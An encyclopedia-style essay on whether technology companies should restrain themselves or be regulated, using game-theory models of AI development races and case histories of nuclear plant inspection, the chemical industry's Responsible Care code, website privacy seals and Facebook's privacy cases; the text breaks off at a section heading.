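# Technology companies, self-restraint and regulation

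## What self-restraint and regulation mean, and why slowing down alone is costly

In the technology industry, self-restraint is a company's decision to delay, limit or withhold a product that it could legally sell. Regulation puts some or all of that decision under rules that someone else can enforce. The two differ over who should decide whether a powerful digital product is too risky to sell, the company that built it or the law. Chemical makers and nuclear plant operators faced versions of this question from the late 1970s, social media companies faced it in the 2010s, and makers of artificial intelligence (AI) face it now.

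In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked in reply whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Two months later Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted by the Newsweek reporter Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

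### From self-restraint to external regulation

Scholars differ in how they classify the arrangements between leaving everything to the company and leaving everything to the state. Cetina-Presuel describes self-regulation as a continuum from purely voluntary measures to co-regulation, in which public and private bodies share the work. Chellew and Kingsford Smith, writing about the professions in *Regulatory structures*, distinguish four structures: self-regulation, direct regulation by government, co-regulation, and an indirect form called meta-regulation, which relies more on broad principles than on detailed rules. The following terms cover most arrangements for technology companies, from loosest to strictest.

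- *Self-restraint* is one company's decision to hold a product back without any legal duty to do so. Anthropic, by its own account, put off training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security.
- *Industry self-regulation* means rules that companies in an industry write and apply to themselves together. Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry, is an example.
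- *Supervised self-regulation* means rules that a private body applies while a government authorises and oversees it, as when a statute gives a professional association a formal role in policing its members.
- *External regulation* means duties that the law sets and that a public authority or the courts enforce. A drug agency that must approve a medicine before anyone may sell it is the familiar case.

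Real schemes do not always fit on one step. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants, but it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions. In a looser version of this arrangement, companies write their own rules knowing that the state could step in. *The Notions of Regulation and Self-Regulation in Political Science* describes such private rules as made "in the shadow of" the state. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise, made by a single company or a whole industry, that carries no legal penalty of its own. Schemes differ so much in design that an evidence review published by the UK government found it difficult to generalise about self-regulation and co-regulation.

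### The arguments on each side

People who favour voluntary action argue that the engineers who built a system understand it better than any official does. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, another AI company, at the time, warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that regulators who cannot assess a system's risks may end up far too strict or far too lax. Supporters also say that companies can act within days, while a legislature may need years, and that companies can revise their rules as the product changes and apply them across borders. Komaitis, in *Voluntary Initiatives as a source of policy-making on the Internet* (2013), claimed this last advantage for voluntary schemes online, where it is often unclear whose law applies. Finally, supporters argue that voluntary action avoids bad or premature law. Scott, in *A Meta-Regulatory Turn?*,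 holds that highly prescriptive rules are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive. Laws are also open to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry instead of the public.

People who favour outside rules reply that a company that waits loses ground to competitors that do not. Harm often falls on people who neither made nor bought the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of a biased risk-assessment tool in a criminal court, which hurts defendants and not the officials who paid for it. A company can also drop a promise that becomes inconvenient, and one that judges the safety of its own product has a financial interest in the result.

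### Two companies and a choice of speed

Even without rivals, a cautious company spends time and money on testing, careful data collection and research into its product's effects. With rivals, it can also lose first place. The first company to market can win customers who then find it troublesome to switch, and it can secure scarce hardware, data and staff before anyone else. Askell and colleagues add that a careful product may perform worse, like a self-driving car that its maker limits to low speeds, and that a careful company will decline to build some lucrative products.

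Suppose two companies, A and B, are building similar products. Each can be cautious (test fully and wait) or fast (release early). The payoffs are profits, in any unit.

| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 8 |
| **A is fast** | A earns 8, B earns 2 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B is cautious, A earns 6 by being cautious and 8 by being fast. If B is fast, A earns 2 by being cautious and 3 by being fast. A earns more by being fast in both cases, so it does not need to guess what B will do. B has the same payoffs and reasons the same way. Both therefore go fast and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had been cautious.

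Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because even if A believes B's promise to be cautious, A still does best by going fast. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI industry in July, after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signatories said that competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone.

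A public authority could change these payoffs by fining a fast company 3 whenever it catches one. If the chance of catching it is *p*, the average fine is 3*p*. Beside a cautious rival, a fast company then earns 8 − 3*p*. Once *p* is above two thirds, this is less than the 6 it would earn by being cautious. Beside a fast rival, it earns 3 − 3*p*. Once *p* is above one third, this is less than the 2 it would earn by being cautious. So when *p* is above two thirds, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both companies earn 6. When *p* is between one third and two thirds, each company does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the fine slows only one of them.

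A larger fine needs less policing. A fine of 10 works with any chance of detection above one in five, while a fine below 2 fails even if the authority catches every offender. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and Askell and colleagues point out that companies may therefore give too little weight to the rarest and worst disasters.

Fines can also do more harm than good. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reviews models in which many developers race over repeated rounds and copy the strategies that do well. In some short races, punishing every developer that skips safety precautions lowers social welfare because it also stops innovation that was worth its risk. Punishing only developers that had broken a voluntary commitment avoided this over-regulation and still reduced unsafe conduct where safety was the better collective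 choice but developers were not choosing it. These results come from simulated populations, not real industries, but they suggest that voluntary commitments can be useful because they give regulators something to enforce.

Rewarding caution can have the same effect as fining speed. If caution brings in customers or staff worth more than 2, a cautious company earns more than the 8 it would get by speeding up beside a cautious rival, and more than the 4 it would get by speeding up beside a fast one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice and that rivals then became interested in it, and he concludes that good conduct spreads by example. But recruits who come because one company is *more* careful than the other stop being a bonus once both are equally careful. A company that then speeds up earns 8 instead of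 6, unless the staff it attracted leave.

### When verification is enough

The argument so far depends on a company earning 8 when it rushes past a cautious rival. Suppose it earns only 5 and the other figures stay the same. Its product might fail in public and customers might sue, or being first might not be worth much. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that the advantages of coming late often outweigh those of coming first.

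If B is cautious, A now earns 6 by being cautious and 5 by being fast, so it prefers caution. If B is fast, A still earns 2 by being cautious and 3 by being fast, so it prefers speed. Each company wants to do whatever the other does. This is called a Stag Hunt, after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone. The two stable outcomes are both companies being cautious and both being fast, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. If A puts the chance that B will be cautious at *q*, A expects to earn 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) by being cautious and 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) by being fast. Caution earns more when *q* is above one half. If each company can verify that the other is being cautious, *q* is close to 1 and both stay cautious without a fine.

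In the first version, no value of *q* is high enough, because an inspection would only confirm to A that it could earn 8 by speeding up.

This gives some meaning to proposals that can otherwise sound like public relations. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with employee-level access, and described them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They might be nearly sufficient in a Stag Hunt, but in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma they would need to be backed by a penalty.

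Companies face this choice repeatedly, however, which makes verification useful even with the 8 in the table. Suppose each company stays cautious until the other goes fast, and then goes fast permanently. A company that breaks the arrangement earns 8 once and 3 in every later round, instead of 6 in every round. Breaking it does not pay if the company values next round's profit at 40 per cent or more of this round's. If the rival takes one extra round to notice, the company earns 8 twice and that threshold rises to about 63 per cent, so slow detection makes restraint harder to keep up.

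The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built a fuller model of the same problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose, at every moment, a development speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed *g* below the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Pacing, in this model, means holding capability at the level that safety work can support.

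The result depends on the effective hazard, roughly the disaster rate that a firm faces if it races from the threshold onwards. Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), two firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain pacing permanently, because either would gain by racing. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not. Between these cut-offs, both pacing and permanent racing are stable. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. In one example the effective hazard is 0.9, so both firms would be better off pacing. Yet a leader that slows down beside a rival that always races gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing at once, and this gap is enough to keep the race going.

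Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new models for a while before release, as AI companies do. A firm that races in secret builds up a lead before its rival can respond, so when risk is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Embedded evaluators would help there by shortening the delay, but not where the risk to the firms is low, since those firms would race even if they couldn't hide their models.

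### Which case is the real one

Many disputes about restraint are about which payoffs are right, as in the argument over an AI race between countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each country's security depends on its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while the other continues becomes less secure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes differently, giving mutual restraint 6, racing alone 5, mutual racing 3 and restraint alone 2. With these payoffs, cooperation is viable given limited verification and enforcement that both sides accept.

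The two papers disagree about one cell of the table, the value of racing ahead while the other side holds back. Someone who thinks the first very powerful system brings a lasting advantage would put it at 8, or 80, while someone who thinks a rushed system is likely to harm its own maker would put it at 5 or less. Companies act on their estimate of this value, so a mistaken estimate can be enough to cause a race. Askell and colleagues note that correcting the estimate can sometimes end the race.

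The companies may have no dilemma at all. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, but unsafe play carries a risk of disaster that builds up over the race. Over a whole race, two safe players can each expect 59, and two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better for the players only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent. Below that, neither player would want a rule that made them both play safe.

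### What the two-company example leaves out

Real industries have more than two companies, and one careless company can be enough to put the public at risk, as Amodei argues in the essay that Stanton reports. In the Stag Hunt, mutual caution becomes harder to sustain as companies join. With one rival, caution is A's better choice only if A thinks that rival is more likely than not to be cautious. With four rivals, any one of which could reduce A's payoff to 2, A must think each is at least about 84 per cent likely to be cautious (if the four decide independently).

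Some rivals are also in other countries. In the first version of the example, a fine that applies to A but not B makes A cautious and leaves B fast, so A earns 2 and B earns 8. A is then worse off than in the race, where it earned 3. American companies and officials make this objection about China, according to Axios. Companies can also move, so Askell and colleagues warn that national rules might lead countries to compete for AI companies instead of making the companies more careful.

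The largest omission is the harm to people outside the companies. The payoffs are the companies' profits, so harm to other people counts only to the extent that they can sue, complain or stop buying. Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same limit, since a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. A risk small enough for firms to race can therefore be far larger than the public would accept.

Agreement between rivals is not always good for outsiders. Companies in a price war would all be better off if they agreed to stop, but the war benefits their customers, which is why antitrust law forbids rivals to end it by fixing prices. An agreement to slow down together can look similar to price fixing, and Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and would need the government's support.

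## Chemical makers, nuclear plants and early websites: self-regulation from 1979 to 2001

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, which hurt the whole American nuclear industry. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. That December the companies that ran the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Chemical makers adopted a common code of conduct ten years later, and commercial websites began buying privacy certificates in the late 1990s. Companies in all three industries wanted to win back trust and, to varying degrees, to keep the government out. The nuclear scheme has by far the best reputation of the three but is also the hardest to test.

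### Inspecting nuclear plants

INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. Every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends two weeks at a site, watching the work and reviewing operating data, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The team lists strengths and weaknesses, and the plant's managers reply in writing, saying what they will do about the weaknesses. The public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets legal minimums. INPO's criteria are broader and more demanding, according to *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a 1991 report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

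To keep companies from ignoring these reports, INPO grades each plant with a number and presents the findings to the chief executive in person. It also shows the grades at a yearly conference to the other chief executives, who could lose their own businesses because of one badly run plant. Ellis, who used to run INPO, listed the conference, the grades and pressure from the industry among the reasons the system works. If a plant still does not improve, INPO can go to the company's board. Wallace, in a presentation on the institute, said this pressure can end in a shutdown or the replacement of executives. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to close plants, or to delay starting them, until they had fixed specific safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

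INPO did not have this authority from the start. Wallace said that some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and that after a review by senior executives it had more power than before.

The grades also matter financially because they affect what a plant pays the industry's collective insurer. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear accidents, every reactor owner must contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger critical of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He may be overstating this, but a reactor owner, unlike the companies in the two-company example, shares the cost of a rival's accident and so has a reason to pay for inspectors.

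INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it has twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, the NRC, which could then inspect for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. The management scholars King and Lenox recount this history in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* and quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave the first in-depth account of how the industry changed after Three Mile Island and treated its self-regulation as a surprising success.

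INPO's share of that success is hard to establish. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the NRC was also changing its own rules after 1979. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But an INPO executive estimates that a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so operators had reason to prevent shutdowns even without an inspector.

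Supporters also point out that the United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. Expectations in the 1980s were much worse. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50. At that rate, the chance of getting through the next forty years without a severe accident would have been about one in four. The clean record is therefore moderate evidence that the plants became safer, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

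The same commissioner accused his colleagues of hostility to their own regulatory mission, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of the NRC as a gorilla in the closet. Perhaps the NRC needed only the power to close a plant, and INPO supplied the will to use it. But relying on a private inspector left the public less informed. The GAO found that the NRC sometimes skipped its own public notice of a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry, and INPO's warnings were not public. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that the campaign group Public Citizen compared secret INPO reports with public NRC ones and found problems that the regulator had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from checking what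 the inspectors found.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, was the chemical industry's turning point. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash found that trade associations impose self-regulatory codes only in industries that the public sees as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

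In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures and specialists, but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by redesigning a production process or, in King and Lenox's example, by using less paper in its offices.

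Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members who persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far rivals can punish one another for breaking a joint code.

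A scheme like this can go wrong in two ways, according to economists. Bad performers may join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), and members may sign the code but not do the work it requires (moral hazard). Defenders of voluntary codes argued that shame, shared values and the exchange of good ideas would still lead companies to improve. King and Lenox tested these competing claims.

King and Lenox used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, in which American factories must report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound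 of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in that year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. They compared how fast members and non-members improved from one year to the next, allowing for things such as size and how well known the company was.

Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved their position relative to similar plants more slowly than non-members did. The effect of membership was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each firm only with itself over time, but that test drew only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore warned against asserting that the programme did harm, and were more confident that it had not sped up members' improvement.

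One objection, which they raise themselves, is that members may have reported emissions more carefully at the start and so looked dirtier than they were. Another is that the codes covered more than emissions. Responsible Care might have prevented accidents, which are too rare to show up in this kind of data. Their models also explained only a small part of the differences in how fast firms improved.

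The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and the cuts sped up after 1990 among non-members but not among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led critics to focus on companies that had not joined, since members could point to their membership.

Their data stop in 1996, when members still assessed themselves. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Terry Yosie, who ran the programme for the industry, answered the study by pointing to a new management system in place of the old codes and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that according to a federal report his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. King has a stake in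 this claim of reform, and he does not support it with a repeat of the emissions comparison. In principle, outside checks address moral hazard because companies no longer assess themselves. Whether they do so in practice depends a lot on who the checkers are, as the case of early websites shows.

### Privacy surveys and privacy seals

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its policy for internet commerce, the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. On privacy, this meant that websites would write their own rules and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, would monitor their progress.

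The FTC measured websites against four practices: notice (telling visitors what information the site collects and why), choice (letting them refuse further uses of it), access (letting them see and correct it) and security (protecting it). Its first survey, in 1998, covered about 1,400 sites. More than 85 per cent collected personal information, but only 14 per cent gave any notice of what they did with it, and about 2 per cent had a comprehensive privacy policy. Congress passed a law on children's data that year, and the FTC gave the rest of the industry more time.

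Sites quickly posted privacy statements, the part that was easiest to count. A 1999 survey found many more statements than before, but only 10 per cent of sites had ones that even touched on all four practices (FTC, 2000). The FTC's own survey in 2000 found that 88 per cent of a random sample of busy commercial sites said something about privacy, as did all of the busiest sites it examined. Yet only 20 per cent of the random sample even partly implemented all four practices, and the FTC (2000) announced that self-regulation alone had not adequately protected consumers.

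The headline rise from 14 to 88 per cent therefore makes the policy look more successful than it was. Commissioner Thomas Leary argued in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that a site that merely mentions privacy may lead visitors to believe that it protects them, and that a mass of differing statements could leave them more confused than before.

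Privacy seals were meant to spare visitors from reading a site's privacy policy. A private organisation would check the site's practices and let it display a badge. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, charged websites up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the badge were more trustworthy than sites without it.

Edelman reasoned that a seal is informative only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. He identified untrustworthy sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each web form a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs a site offered on a clean virtual computer and looked for spyware. He matched the results for about half a million popular sites with TRUSTe's membership list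 of January 2006.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, against 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. The difference persisted when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail an automatic test. None of the 28 sites TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, but the untrustworthy share of its members rose to 3.4 per cent by 2006 as sites with more controversial practices signed up. TRUSTe mostly relied on applicants to assess themselves, and it earned a fee only if it approved them. It had revoked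 two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards led it to require a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site it certified had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result, since a site can fix its privacy policy and still share its users' addresses. One email address given to a certified site, Maxmoolah.com, received 485 emails a week from many different senders. The weakest point in Edelman's test is that TRUSTe had no rule against spyware or heavy emailing at the time, so he was judging sites by what visitors would take the seal to mean rather than by TRUSTe's rules. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

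A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. That was too few for the difference to be statistically significant, but there was no sign of adverse selection. BBBOnLine vetted applicants in detail, which caused a backlog. It had issued 631 certificates when it closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

### Asking for a law, and dropping the request

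In its May 2000 report *Privacy Online*, issued on a 3–2 vote, the FTC asked Congress to require all four practices of consumer-oriented commercial sites that collect personal information. The request was modest by the standards of other industries. It would have set a legal minimum, which the Congressional Research Service's *Online Privacy Protection* describes as complementing self-regulation.

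*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and the change of policy unwarranted. Swindle had a case, because privacy statements had gone from rare to nearly universal in two years without a law, and the share of sites that at least partly followed all four practices seemed to be rising too. Given that trend, someone could reasonably have argued for giving the policy another two years. The counterargument is that the agency's threat to ask for a law had produced the trend, and that a threat loses its force if it is never carried out.

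Senators showed interest at a hearing three days after the report came out, but they considered no specific legislation, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, announced that the agency would stop asking for a general privacy law and would instead increase the resources it devoted to enforcing existing laws by about half. He doubted that anyone yet knew how to write a workable general law. Banks had just mailed out millions of privacy notices under a 1999 financial law, and hardly anyone could understand them.

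### When breaking a promise is illegal

Much of the enforcement Muris had in mind rested on an old rule, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

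A site that promises never to sell its customers' addresses and then sells them has broken federal law, even if no law required the promise or forbade the sale. The FTC brought its first internet privacy case on this basis in 1998, alleging that GeoCities, which hosted people's home pages, had misrepresented how it used its members' information. The company settled. States have similar laws. New York obtained $1.1 million from Datran Media, a marketing firm that had bought the details of 7.2 million people from Gratis Internet in violation of Gratis's privacy policy, according to Livingston, who notes that Gratis maintained its innocence. TRUSTe had certified Gratis and, according to Edelman, cleared it after complaints in 2004.

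This turns a voluntary commitment into something that regulators can enforce, as in the race simulations. The commitment in those simulations was clear, but a real internet company could choose its own wording, and if it promised nothing, it could not be punished for breaking a promise. The rule therefore gave companies a reason to write vague policies. In 2000 the FTC complained about privacy policies that were ambiguous or subject to change without notice, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*. The penalty for a first offence was also light, since the FTC could normally only order a company to stop, and could seek fines only if the company then violated the order.

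In 2014 the FTC applied the rule to a seal company, alleging that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly re-check of certified sites more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

### Doing just enough to prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains in economic terms why companies act before a law exists. Getting a law passed takes money and effort from the public, because people have to organise, campaign and lobby. Companies can therefore prevent a law by improving just enough that people no longer think further improvement is worth fighting for.

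A simplified example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose a factory's neighbours value each unit of pollution it cuts at 1, and a campaign costing them 25 would win a law that forces a total cut of 60 units. If the factory does nothing, the neighbours gain 60 − 25 = 35 by campaigning, so they campaign. If the factory voluntarily cuts 35 units, a law would add only another 25, which equals the cost of the campaign, so they have no reason to campaign. The factory therefore cuts only 35 units.

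Nobody loses in this case, because the neighbours end up with 35 either way and the factory avoids 25 units of cuts and a political fight. The factory cuts more when the neighbours could organise more easily. It would have to cut 50 units if a campaign cost them 10, and would cut nothing if a campaign cost 60 or more. Maxwell and colleagues found this pattern in data on toxic releases. A greater threat of regulation, which they measured by growth in the membership of conservation groups, led firms to release less.

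Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the chemical industry was cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. That is consistent with the finding that Responsible Care members improved no faster than other firms, since such pressure can affect a whole industry whether or not a particular company has signed a code.

Voluntary cuts leave the public worse off when it could have had the law with little spending of its own. If an agency was going to bring in the 60-unit rule anyway, at no expense to the neighbours, and drops it because of a voluntary cut of 35, the neighbours get 25 units less reduction. Website privacy in 1999 looks more like this case. The FTC was doing the surveying and lobbying at public expense, and it held off from requesting legislation partly because of what companies had done voluntarily.

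It also matters whether the improvement lasts and whether people can see how large it is. In the model, companies prevent a law by investing, and a factory that has installed a filter will probably keep it, but a website can rewrite its privacy policy the day after a bill fails. And if the neighbours believe that the factory has cut 35 units when it has cut 5, they will give up a campaign that would have been worth 30 to them after costs. King and Lenox worried about this because a trade association can protect its members by improving their public image without reducing pollution.

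*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter environmental rules, most of all when every company in an industry had joined. This does not prove that people were fooled, since the neighbours in the example also rationally settle for less than the law would give them. A law can also require too much. If each unit beyond 35 cost the factory 2 and was worth 1 to the neighbours, the two together would be better off without the law.

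Self-regulation also carries a risk for companies. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, show that if the law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from firms that have already shown they can do more, so a company that expects this may prefer to look less capable than it is.

### Why the nuclear scheme was different

Funding, origins and voluntary membership do not explain the differences among the three schemes. INPO's members pay for it, just as TRUSTe's clients paid TRUSTe. All three schemes began as a response to distrust and were voluntary on paper.

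INPO's funding differed from the others' because all its members stood to lose from a lax inspection. If it gave a dangerous plant a generous grade, every other owner risked having to pay a share of the damages from an accident, which could possibly end the industry. When TRUSTe certified a spammer, it kept the fee, and its honest members lost a little of the badge's value if anyone noticed. Chemical makers were in between. Bhopal hurt all of them, but the harm reached other companies through public opinion, which a good advertising campaign could also improve.

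Nuclear operators were also few, and hardly competed with one another. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that in 2011 INPO was inspecting 104 reactors belonging to 26 utilities. King and Lenox note that government regulation had reduced economic competition among operators, so they could share safety lessons without giving away an advantage. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill admired INPO but thought it would be harder to reproduce in oil drilling, where the industry is organised differently. In *Changing Business as Usual* the commission concluded that the oil industry would not reduce its risks adequately without effective government oversight, and that oversight alone would not be enough.

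Finally, INPO's inspectors visited plants, and an agency that could close a plant backed them up. Responsible Care had neither inspectors nor such backing during the years that King and Lenox studied. The FTC could punish a website for a false statement but had no licence to revoke, because websites did not need one. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have nothing to gain by sparing it.

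Three industries are too few to establish which of these features made self-regulation work, since the nuclear industry had all of them at once. BBBOnLine offers some evidence. It had no more legal power behind it than TRUSTe did, and its careful vetting seems to have kept bad sites out. But companies that did not want the scrutiny could go elsewhere, and most did. Careful inspection can therefore make a seal reliable without making the industry safe. That is a problem for anyone hoping to copy INPO in another industry, as some AI executives and commentators proposed in 2026.

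INPO may have the same problem. By April 2026, Camacho reports, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Most of the newcomers have never built a reactor, and some want to own their plants instead of selling them to utilities that already belong to INPO. One company said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. The NRC was planning fewer inspections of existing plants, and its chairman justified this by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture.

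## Social media companies and evidence of harm, 2016 to 2026

Facebook grew up under the approach American regulators settled for in 2001, when the FTC could act against broken privacy promises but had no general privacy law to enforce. In 2012 the agency closed such a case against Facebook with an order that forbade the company to mislead users about their privacy again. The order gave Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, a legal reason to describe its product honestly, but at several points over the next decade its public statements were more reassuring than what its staff knew.

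### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 an academic put a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook's rules at the time let the quiz collect data about their friends too. The academic passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. IBTimes UK's *Meta Hit With $25 Billion Penalty for Misleading Users* puts the number of profiles involved at up to 87 million.

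Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015. It told the firm to delete the data but did not tell the users, who found out from newspapers in March 2018. In the meantime, it warned investors only that someone might misuse its users' data. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused Facebook of presenting misuse it knew had happened as hypothetical, and the company paid $100 million in 2019 to settle. The FTC obtained $5 billion the same year after accusing the company of breaking the 2012 order.

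Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, apologised to Congress in April 2018. He accepted that some regulation of internet companies was inevitable and assured senators that users own and control what they post. Schuettler (2026) reports in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* that a New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, ruled in October 2026 that the company's promise of control was false and that it had deceived users intentionally.

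Jurors in that case had found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026). They counted one violation for every person in the audience of each statement, for a total of more than 43 million. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, or about $219 billion in total, and Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, about $570 per violation. That amount depends more on the size of the audience than on any measured harm. Meta argued that the state had not proved that any consumer was misled, asked for a cap of $3.45 billion, and has said it will appeal.

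### The 2019 call for regulation

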